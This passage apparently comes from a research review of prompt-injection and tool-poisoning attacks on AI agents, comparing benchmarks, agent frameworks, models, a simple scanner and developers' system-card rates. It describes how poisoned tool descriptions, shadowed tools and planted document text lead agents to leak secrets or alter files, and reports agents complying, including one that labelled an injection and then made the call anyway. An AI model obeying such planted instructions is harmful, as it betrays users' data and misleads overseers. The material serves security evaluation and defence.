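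In a related attack called tool shadowing, a hostile server interferes with the agent's use of another server's tool. This attack succeeded 20.0% of the time on Claude Desktop, 53.3% on OpenAI's host and 6.7% on Cursor. The average success rate over all seven server attacks was between 75% and 78% for each product, so someone choosing between them on the averages alone would miss these differences.

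### Effects in a sandbox and on web pages

MCP-TDP reports the highest rates of the six benchmarks. GPT-4o reached at least 98% in all six risk categories, which cover running commands, injecting code, leaking sensitive information, misusing external communication, misusing files and bypassing permissions. The other seven models averaged between 72.3% and 98.0%.

Attacks succeeded more often when Liu and colleagues altered the description of a tool already in the environment (95.2%) than when they introduced a new tool with a hostile description (82.8%). They compare this to people's trust in familiar things.

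The category figures call for some caution because they don't fit the benchmark's size. A rate that rounds to 98% requires at least 40 runs, or eight cases with five runs each. Such rates appear in five of the six categories, which would together need at least 40 cases, but the benchmark has only 32. The overall finding of very high rates does not depend on these details, but differences of a few points between models may mean nothing.

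The WebMCP study found lower rates on newer models. When a hostile tool's description presented it as a required step in the user's task, data reached the attacker in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. Agents still completed the user's task in 81% of runs, so users would often have seen nothing wrong. Replacing a legitimate tool with a hostile one of the same name succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the method. However, agents then completed only 17% or 18% of tasks, which would make the attack easier to notice.

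Lee and colleagues also tested the annotation that marks a tool as read-only. In one experiment, agents called a hostile tool with this label and no hostile description in 87% of runs. In another, the label's average success rate was only 6%. The tool's name probably explains part of the gap. The first experiment did not isolate the label's effect, because the hostile tool's name suggested a company audit and the neutral tool it was compared with had a different name. Elsewhere in the study, a plausible business name achieved 39% without any instruction in the description.

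All of these tests ran on a software substitute for WebMCP, outside the full security model of a real browser. Rates in a browser that supports the protocol directly could differ.

### Does capability raise susceptibility?

MCPTox and MSB both conclude that more capable models are more susceptible because they are better at following instructions and using tools, but the data support a narrower claim. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) repeated the MCPTox version of this conclusion in November.

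The best evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from testing the same model with reasoning on and off, as MCPTox did with four sizes of Qwen3.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. MSB found a smaller increase for Qwen3 8B, from 47.2% to 57.1%, while the share of user tasks the model completed rose from 51.2% to 65.0%. The attack rate alone does not show whether a model without reasoning resisted the instruction or was unable to carry it out.

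Size has no such steady effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less susceptible than the 32-billion one. The largest model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, which explains part of the irregularity. When the models are ordered by parameters in use, susceptibility rises with size except in the 14-billion model.

Comparisons between model families fit less well with the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. In MCPTox, the attack success rate was 70.2% for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, and 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model than either.

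Across the ten models in MSB, those that completed more user tasks on average also tended to have higher average attack success rates. The correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.81. GPT-5 is the clearest exception, with the second-highest task completion and a below-average attack success rate. The test's design partly explains the correlation, because both the user's task and the attack require the agent to call tools correctly, so a model that struggles with tools will do badly at both.

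For description injection alone, the correlation between the two measures falls to 0.06. It is 0.31 if task completion is averaged over all the attack types for which MSB reports it. With only ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o-mini completed the most user tasks in these cases (94.4%) and almost never followed the planted instruction. But task completion during an attack is an imperfect measure of ability, because a successful attack can interrupt the task.

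Zong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between task success and attack success across 13 models (p = 0.04), which accounts for about a third of the variation. They describe a trade-off that "may exist". GPT-4o completed the fewest tasks, 9.0%, but had an above-average attack success rate of 42.0%. They found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but they compared different models, which is weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

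Liu and colleagues call the pattern a "Paradox of Capability" and suggest that less capable models sometimes escaped harm because they could not follow a complicated attack. But a general lack of ability does not explain well why Qwen3 32B was their least susceptible model. It completed 98.0% of user requests, the second-highest share of the eight models. Its low average susceptibility comes mainly from two categories, running commands (15%) and bypassing permissions (48%). In the other four, its susceptibility ranged from 81% to 98%.

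Changes between model generations are also inconsistent. In the WebMCP study's test of description injection, the rate was 72% for GPT-4o and 78% for GPT-5.4, but it fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent needs some skill with tools to carry out an attack, and reasoning can make it more likely to act on a planted instruction. Above that minimum skill level, results vary too much between developers and attack types to predict an agent's vulnerability from its capability.

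### Deletion, alteration and theft

Few of these rates measure the loss of a user's data. The WebMCP study measured only data theft. It counted an attack as successful whenever information reached the attacker, even in the two tasks that involved an online purchase and a driver installation.

MCPTox includes cases of both reading private files and redirecting messages. Redirecting an email may leak data, and it is also an unauthorised action with an outside effect. MCPTox groups its main results by the kind of instruction, so they include no separate rate for destructive actions. MCPSecBench likewise classifies attacks by technique. Its explicit data-theft attack succeeded in every trial on all three products, but its 100% rate for tool poisoning does not measure how often deletions occurred.

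The six attacker goals in MSB are more varied. The first five are to change a stored phone number, end a running process, write a remote-access key to a file, copy a phone number into a file, and copy a list of the agent's tools into a file. The sixth is to leak the model's name. The published rates combine the first five goals, so readers cannot compare how often agents copied a phone number with how often they changed one.

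In MCP-SafetyBench, descriptions that call for harmful file operations succeeded in about 12% of cases on average, though each model faced only seven such cases. Descriptions containing shell commands, which can include deletion commands, succeeded in about 20% of cases on average.

MCP-TDP comes closest to testing deletion directly. Its file misuse category covers deleting critical files, but also reading files without permission and tampering with them, so its rates too do not measure deletion alone. The rate was 100% for GPT-4o, 96% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, and between 62% and 65% for the other five models. The average of about 77% was the lowest of the six categories.

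Some DeepSeek and Claude agents in MCP-TDP carried out the planted instruction, noticed that the result conflicted with the user's request and tried to undo it, for example by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues describe this behaviour but do not report how often it occurred or how often the repair worked. A repair could work only where the agent still had a copy of the data or another way to reverse the action, so it could not undo an email already sent.

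## A test of twelve agent frameworks with calls that run

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that fetches the tool lists, passes them to the model and runs the calls the model requests. A framework could therefore stop an attack by inspecting a tool description before the model reads it, or by refusing to run a suspicious call. The benchmarks of poisoned descriptions mostly compared models, so they don't show whether frameworks do either.

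Shaikh and Montaruli tested this in July 2026 and published the results in November. They compared 12 configurations: 11 frameworks, each with more than 500,000 downloads a month, and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They ran each configuration with each of 18 models on each of 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations, which they call cells.

### An honest server, a hostile server and a planted secret

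In every cell, the agent connected to two MCP servers. The honest server had five working tools: three for listing, reading and writing files, and two for making web requests. The hostile server supplied the planted instructions, which were in a tool description in 26 of the 45 scenarios. The other 19 used routes such as schema text, annotations and tool results.

The researchers placed a file containing a made-up secret in the agent's working folder and used their own web server as the attacker's address. The agent then got one harmless request from the user and worked on it without further input.

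An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address or the secret appeared in the arguments of a tool call that ran, or if a request reached the web server during the scenario. Calls that the model wrote but the framework never ran did not count, so the rule is stricter than MCPTox's.

The researchers also graded 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, and their final grades agreed with the oracles' verdicts. They searched the transcripts of resisted attacks for cases where the secret went to another destination and found none.

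Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 scored cells, or 22.9%. Another 237 cells ended in errors, and the researchers skipped 268, mostly because four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. The main group of attacks, which used tool descriptions, succeeded in 27.2% of cells, while instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 cells.

### What the receipts prove

The 2,113 successes differ in how much harm they demonstrate.

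| Strongest evidence in the cell | Cells | Share of successes | Share of scored cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request without the secret reached the address | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| A harmful call ran, but the web server logged nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The first two rows total 742 cells with an outside receipt, or 8.1% of those scored. Nearly all of the other 1,371 attacks could not have produced a receipt. In 1,067 cells, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the hostile server's stand-in tools, which never used the network. In another 290, the agent read a planted file, which involves no network traffic either. The remaining 14 were calls to tools the scenario had ruled out.

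If every stand-in had been a real tool that sent its request, 1,809 cells (19.6% of those scored) would have had a receipt. The recorded 8.1% is therefore a lower bound on how often these agents would have contacted the attacker. The 2.8% for confirmed leaks is also a lower bound, because some calls to stand-ins may have carried the secret, and an attacker running a real hostile server would receive a call's arguments as soon as the call ran.

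The 290 file reads are the weakest successes. In each, the agent opened a file the attacker wanted, but the test recorded no attempt to send it anywhere. Without these cells, the overall rate would be 19.8%.

The study's main limitation is that both oracles detect only data theft, so it did not measure damage to data or loss of service. The honest server had no tool for deleting files, and although an agent could have overwritten one, neither oracle would have detected it. The 22.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agents would delete a user's files or make a payment. A model might be more or less likely to delete a file than to send a web request.

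### Nine configurations with similar averages

| Configuration | Successes / scored cells | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 37 / 810 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 123 / 742 | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 189 / 808 | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 189 / 806 | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 172 / 726 | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 195 / 810 | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 192 / 792 | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 190 / 754 | 25.2% |
| OpenAI's bare interface | 200 / 792 | 25.3% |
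| Agno | 190 / 742 | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 179 / 685 | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 257 / 748 | 34.4% |

Nine of the twelve configurations fall between 23.4% and 26.1%. The bare interface is one of them, so the other eight gave almost no protection on average beyond what the model provided. A chi-squared test on the nine showed no sign of a difference (χ² = 3.30, p = 0.91). Every framework was tested with the same models and scenarios, so the cells are not independent, and Shaikh and Montaruli treat the statistic as descriptive rather than as a formal test.

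The three outliers have technical explanations, and none of them involves a defence that anyone designed against poisoned tools.

**Pydantic AI** does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name. In 14 scenarios the hostile server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so registration failed and the attack never reached the model. The study scored the 250 affected cells as resisted. Without them, the rate is 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, which is in the middle of the main group.

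**AG2** rarely completed the outgoing calls requested in poisoned tool descriptions, and the web server never logged a request from it. Of the 37 attacks that succeeded against it, 24 were file reads. The low rate held for all 18 models, which suggests that AG2's software is the cause. The models still wrote the harmful calls, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn that those calls would run if the tools were connected differently. They advise against treating AG2 as a hardened framework.

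**smolagents** has the model write Python code and presents each tool as a Python object with documentation text. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to this format. That is plausible, but they did not test smolagents with ordinary definitions, so other features of the framework could be responsible.

The way the researchers connected the servers may also have made the frameworks look more alike than they are. In LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex, the standard adapters fail or drop one definition when two tools share a name. For these five, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the hostile definition. Some of the five might have blocked part of the same 14 scenarios by accident, as Pydantic AI did, if the researchers had used the standard adapters.

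The framework can also matter more to a single model than the averages over 18 models suggest. Across the nine similar configurations, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest rates is 10.2 percentage points, and the gap for Llama 4 Maverick is 36.5. Each model faced at most 45 scenarios per framework, so 10.2 points corresponds to four or five scenarios. When the researchers repeated the whole test, the verdict changed in 6.5% of cells, or about three in every 45, so part of a typical gap may be chance. Llama 4 Maverick's gap is about 16 scenarios, which is too large to explain that way.

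*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a November study of whether agents follow banking rules, found a similar pattern without any attacks. Each of five agent designs handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly, averaged over four models. But the choice of design had a significant effect on two of the models and none on a third. One model ranked first of the four in one design and last in another, although the study cautions that the differences between neighbouring ranks are within the margin of error.

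### Differences between models

| Model | Successes / scored cells | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
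| GLM-5 | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 / 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 / 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 / 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Rates vary far more between models, from 0.4% to 49.7%, than between frameworks. For an agent built on one of the nine similar configurations, changing the model would, on average, help much more than changing the framework.

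The models also differed in whether they showed signs of recognising the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 cells, about 42% of those scored for it, and cited the poisoned description as the reason. No model in MCPTox reached a refusal rate of 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in only 17 cells, and attacks on it succeeded in 77. Amazon Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with no sign of recognising the instruction as malicious.

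In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the attacker's text was a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but an auditor who read only the model's comments could have scored all four as safe.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B had the same rate in all nine similar configurations. This may be because they seldom called tools in those frameworks, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed the user's task without an attack.

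Poor tool use is much less likely to explain the low rates of the newest Claude models, which are among the most capable in the test. Their results are hard to reconcile with the claim in MCPTox and MSB that more capable models are more susceptible. Shaikh and Montaruli also suggest that models may become easier to attack as they get better at following instructions, but their data do not show a general trend. The rate fell from 14.5% to 1.9% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, but rose from 21.6% to 43.7% between Mistral Large 2 and Mistral Large 3.

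A large public competition also found that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and that success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per model. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its raw capability. However, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) kept the framework fixed and found that more capable models were more susceptible to its attack, which targets the software packages that a coding agent uses.

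Training probably strongly affects whether a model follows a planted instruction. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in safety training, though they did not measure that investment. They also acknowledge that a model may do well partly because its training included similar attacks, since all 45 scenarios build on published techniques.

The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 is therefore a result for fixed attacks of known kinds. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same core model, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own tests of Mythos 5 show how much the setting matters:

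| Test of Claude Mythos 5, with no added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 attempts per scenario by professional testers | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

These attackers had advantages that most real ones lack, such as many tries at the same scenario. Even so, a model that resists nearly all of one set of attacks can fail in more than half the scenarios of another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.8% for Fable 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for the newer Opus 5.

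### The code audit and a simple scanner

To find out why the frameworks made so little difference, Shaikh and Montaruli read their source code. In all eleven, they found where a tool description enters the model's context unchecked. No framework checks descriptions for embedded commands, web addresses, encoded text or unusual length. None lets a developer set a list of approved descriptions, and none compares a server's current descriptions with its earlier ones.

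Some frameworks have features that resemble defences against injection but don't check what a tool description says. Agno can ask a person to confirm a call, which may stop the harmful action. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage after the model has read the poisoned description. Pydantic AI checks that a schema has the right structure, but a hostile sentence passes this check because it is valid text.

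Products built for end users were not much better at checking tool descriptions. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven in November 2025, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI and the coding assistant Cline made partial checks, and the other five made none.

Shaikh and Montaruli then built a scanner to test how well a basic check would work. It flags any description that contains a typical instruction pattern, contains encoded text or is longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

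| Check | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The pattern check accounted for all of the scanner's correct detections, and the other two checks added only false alarms. The scanner missed 25 scenarios because the instructions were outside the description or did not match its patterns. An attacker who knew the rules could presumably reword more instructions to avoid the patterns, so the 44.4% detection rate is probably optimistic for a scanner in wide use.

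The 7.2% false-alarm rate is also a problem because agents often have many tools. If false alarms were independent, a user with 20 harmless tools would have about a 78% chance of at least one (1 − 0.928^20). Of the nine harmless descriptions that were flagged, six were flagged for mentioning another tool by name, which good documentation often does. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that scanning is a partial control and needs to be combined with other measures, such as alerts when a description changes and checks on tool results.

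### Five rejected reports

Before publication, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Unverified data from servers | The library is meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it |
| LangChain | Tool inputs that bypass schema checks | The software works as intended |
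| The MCP software kit | Descriptions that change after approval | Protection comes from the host's review of tool calls |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changed schemas | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned tool descriptions | Users should vet outside servers like any other external service |

LangChain replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, but the test used AG2, a separate, community-run offshoot of AutoGen.

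Shaikh and Montaruli call the outcome an accountability vacuum, in which each layer of the software relies on another for protection. The vendors have a point when the hostile server runs on the user's own computer, as it did in this study, because such a server is an ordinary program and can often read the user's files without a model's help. Their argument is weaker for a remote server, which has no direct access to the user's files but may be able to use a poisoned description to get the agent to fetch them.

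### AgentFence and the effect of agent design

Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Fence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about frameworks. They gave eight agent designs the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the average rate of what they call security breaks ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. CrewAI (48%) and LlamaIndex (34%) were 14 points apart, compared with two points in the twelve-framework test.

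The agents answered research questions over several turns while the testers gradually introduced 14 kinds of attack, including false search results, corrupted memory, and attempts to run up the user's costs. The agents' designs differed in features such as memory, number of retries, and how one agent hands work to another. When Puppala and colleagues switched off persistent memory in two of the agents, successful attacks through poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%.

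A security break is a much broader event than a harmful tool call.

| Type of security break | Share of all breaks |
|---|---|
| The agent's stored information or goal was corrupted | 31% |
| The agent acted on an instruction from someone without the authority to give it | 27% |
| The agent used a tool without permission or with unsafe arguments | 24% |
| The attack led to a wrong answer or unsuitable evidence | 18% |

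If the 24% for tool misuse applied equally to every design, the rate of tool misuse would be about 7% for LangGraph and 12% for AutoGPT, a gap of 5 points compared with 22 for all breaks together. Attacks that run up costs had the highest average rate, 62%, but the twelve-framework test did not include them. Direct and indirect prompt injection both averaged below 20%.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the published results are not fully consistent. One table marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which the paper defines as breaking in at least 30% of runs. That is incompatible with an average below 20% across the eight. Puppala and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a second model and found that the relative differences between designs persisted, which supports the general finding.

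The two studies do not really conflict. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every framework a single short task, so features such as long-term memory had little chance to affect the results. They also averaged over 18 models, while AgentFence used one for its main results. The 22-point gap in AgentFence is well within the range Shaikh and Montaruli found for individual models, which runs from 0 to 36.5 points even among their nine similar configurations.

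Other comparisons suggest that the software around a model can change the outcome of an attack. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) ran 13 attacks on five models in two frameworks. Agents refused 34 of 65 attacks in AutoGen (52.3%) and 20 of 65 in CrewAI (30.8%). The study provides little evidence about poisoned descriptions today, because most of the attacks were malicious requests typed by the user and the models were from 2024 and 2025.

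Huang and colleagues found that products running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved differently. When a poisoned description called for a deceptive link, Claude Desktop refused and the coding assistant Continue created it, although users could see the real address by hovering. The study graded outcomes as safe, partial or unsafe and gave no success rates, so a single difference like this could be chance.

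In most of the configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the model was the main influence on data theft through poisoned tools, because the frameworks left the decision to it. The software mattered more in AG2, where the rate was low with every model because the harmful calls seldom ran. Software matters most when an attack does not need the model's cooperation. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) studied planted commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments. In three of the seven products tested, including Claude Code, changing the model made almost no difference to the success rate.

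## Experiments with poisoned documents and tool results

Most experiments with poisoned documents and tool results share one design. Researchers give an agent a legitimate request, such as paying a bill, and a simulated environment with mail, files or bank accounts. They plant an instruction with a different goal, such as sending money to a second account, in a document or tool result that the agent must read to complete the request. They then check whether the agent followed the planted instruction, and usually whether it also completed the original request.

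The agent has to read the poisoned item, so the resulting rate applies only to agents that have already encountered an attack. It does not measure how often agents encounter attacks in everyday use.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) covered only part of this design because it ran no tools. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) give InjecAgent's best-known result in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*: attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when the testers reinforced the planted instruction with an extra prompt. The 24% is an average across attacks that harm the user directly and attacks that steal data. Data theft succeeded more often, so the rate for direct harm must have been below 24%.

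AgentDojo, also from 2024, lets the agent work through the whole task with tools that run in a simulation. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. *PI-Hunter* (2026), a study of automated attacks, describes AgentDojo's four settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, an office with email, calendar and files, and a travel-booking service.

AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately. It measures the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate.

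### Why AgentDojo became a weak test

AgentDojo's usual attack surrounds the planted instruction with fixed wording that marks it as important. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that developers have probably trained many newer models on this widely used template. A model with a low score may therefore recognise this one attack without resisting planted instructions in general. They infer that such training took place from the template's popularity and had no access to the training data, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in *BrowseSafe++* is consistent with their argument.

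The tasks are also easy to plan in advance. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the agent can predict from the request alone that it will read the file and then send money. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defence can do well on the other 91 by holding the agent to its first plan. It can also do well by telling the agent to ignore every instruction in outside text, because AgentDojo's documents rarely contain a useful one. Real web pages often contain useful instructions, such as a request to log in before checkout.

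Li and colleagues also object to where the planted text appears. In one AgentDojo case, it is in the main text of a website whose harmless owner would have no reason to put it there. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise simply adding a malicious instruction to the end of a tool's output. Control over a page's main text gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, but crude wording makes the attack easier to spot.

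### AgentDyn's open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to address these problems. It has 60 user tasks, 28 attacker goals and 560 security cases in three settings: shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involves about three applications. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must find and follow. The planted text on web pages is in an advertising banner, which an outsider could plausibly buy.

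*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for testing defences, classifies AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user leaves unspecified. The user leaves the action open in 12 tasks, leaves some argument of the action open in 30, and fully specifies the other 18. In most of the tasks, then, the agent has to base part of its decision on what it reads, so it cannot treat all outside text as mere data.

| Model, with no added defence | User tasks completed without an attack | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
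|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 55.4% | 11.9% |

Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same attack success rate, but Llama completed so few ordinary tasks that its rate is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks. The attacks hardly affected how often the other three models finished the user's work.

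Li and colleagues chose these old models for their main results because newer models' training data probably includes the attack template, which AgentDyn still uses by default. They acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which the agents had kept stopping to do. The rates therefore describe agents working unattended.

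### DTap's copies of real services

Chen and colleagues focused on realism and stronger attacks. DTap has working copies of more than 50 environments, including Gmail, PayPal, Slack and Salesforce, with the same tools that agents use on the real services. A program checks the environment after each run to see, for example, whether an unauthorised payment went through.

An automated attacker wrote the planted material. For each malicious goal, it had up to ten rounds to successfully attack a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1, with feedback after every failure. Chen and colleagues kept the successful attacks, reviewed them by hand and replayed them unchanged against other agents. In 1,998 of the resulting tasks, the user is honest and the attack comes from a third party.

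| Agent software | Model | Attack success rate, honest user | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
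| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |

Claude Code was the most robust agent when the user was the attacker, but with an honest user the personal assistant OpenClaw did better when it ran GPT-5.5. The paper's text nonetheless calls Claude Code the most robust agent.

Every attack in the set had already worked on GPT-5.1, so these rates measure how well those attacks transfer to other agents. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the same malicious goals as plain requests, nearly all refused. The agents could evidently recognise the goals as harmful, but often failed to when the attacker disguised them.

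The 1,998 tasks include poisoned tools as well as poisoned documents. Chen and colleagues report a rate for each route, although both rates include tasks with a malicious user. Planted content in the environment, such as an email, succeeded in 22.2% of cases against GPT-5.4, 19.7% against Claude Code and 26.7% against Google ADK. Poisoned tools succeeded in 41.7%, 31.4% and 63.4%, respectively. MSB found the opposite order on average. The two benchmarks use different models and wording, so neither route can be called more dangerous in general.

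Rates also vary by type of task. Claude Code's rate ranged from 0% in research to 56.0% in coding. Chen and colleagues report lower susceptibility in services that handle money, such as PayPal and travel booking, and suggest that agents are more careful there. Their results for Google ADK do not fit this pattern well. Google ADK's rate was 84.2% in travel, its highest in any domain, and 60.0% in finance.

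Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits frequently made the harmful call and refused afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because these kits let a model send several calls at once, before it has evaluated the consequences of each.

### Public competitions

Competitions draw attacks from many people rather than a single research team. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge whose data Microsoft released, participants emailed an assistant and tried to make it send a message they chose. Hashmi and colleagues sorted the submissions by how far each got.

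| Stage reached | Phase 1 (370,724 submissions) | Phase 2 (90,916 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| The email got past the defence | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| The assistant called a tool | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| The attack succeeded in full | 0.81% | 0.34% |

Many submissions made the assistant call a tool without sending the right message to the right address. Counting any tool call as a success would have given a rate more than ten times as high as requiring the full goal. The assistant had defences, so these figures are not an undefended baseline. They also include failed attempts by participants who were still learning what worked. Even so, participants achieved the full goal about 3,300 times.

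The security company Gray Swan runs competitions, including the one described in the previous section, in which people attack a wider range of agents. It has since turned attacks from them into a fixed benchmark, favouring those that worked on several models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results from it.

### Rates in developers' system cards

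The main source for Claude is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate is the estimated chance that at least one of a given number of attempts works, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
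|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General blocking filters, but none specific to prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Same |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Any that are part of Google's public service |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not stated |

The result for Google's Gemini comes from Anthropic's card. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI 1,810, and the safeguards differed, so the small gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash means little. Fable 5.1's advantage is much larger. Its few failures were mostly in operating a computer through its screen, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use.

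The choice of attacks greatly affects the measured rates, even on this benchmark. Anthropic's September results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are more than double those The Decoder reported earlier. The September tests also ran with the blocking filters on, which may explain part of the change.

Anthropic also reports tests with attacks designed to beat its own models. In coding and computer use, Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. In browsing, the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each pair in the table gives Fable 5.1's rate without and then with safeguards against prompt injection.

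| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 31, then 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 38, then 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% in both cases | 2 of 14 in both cases |
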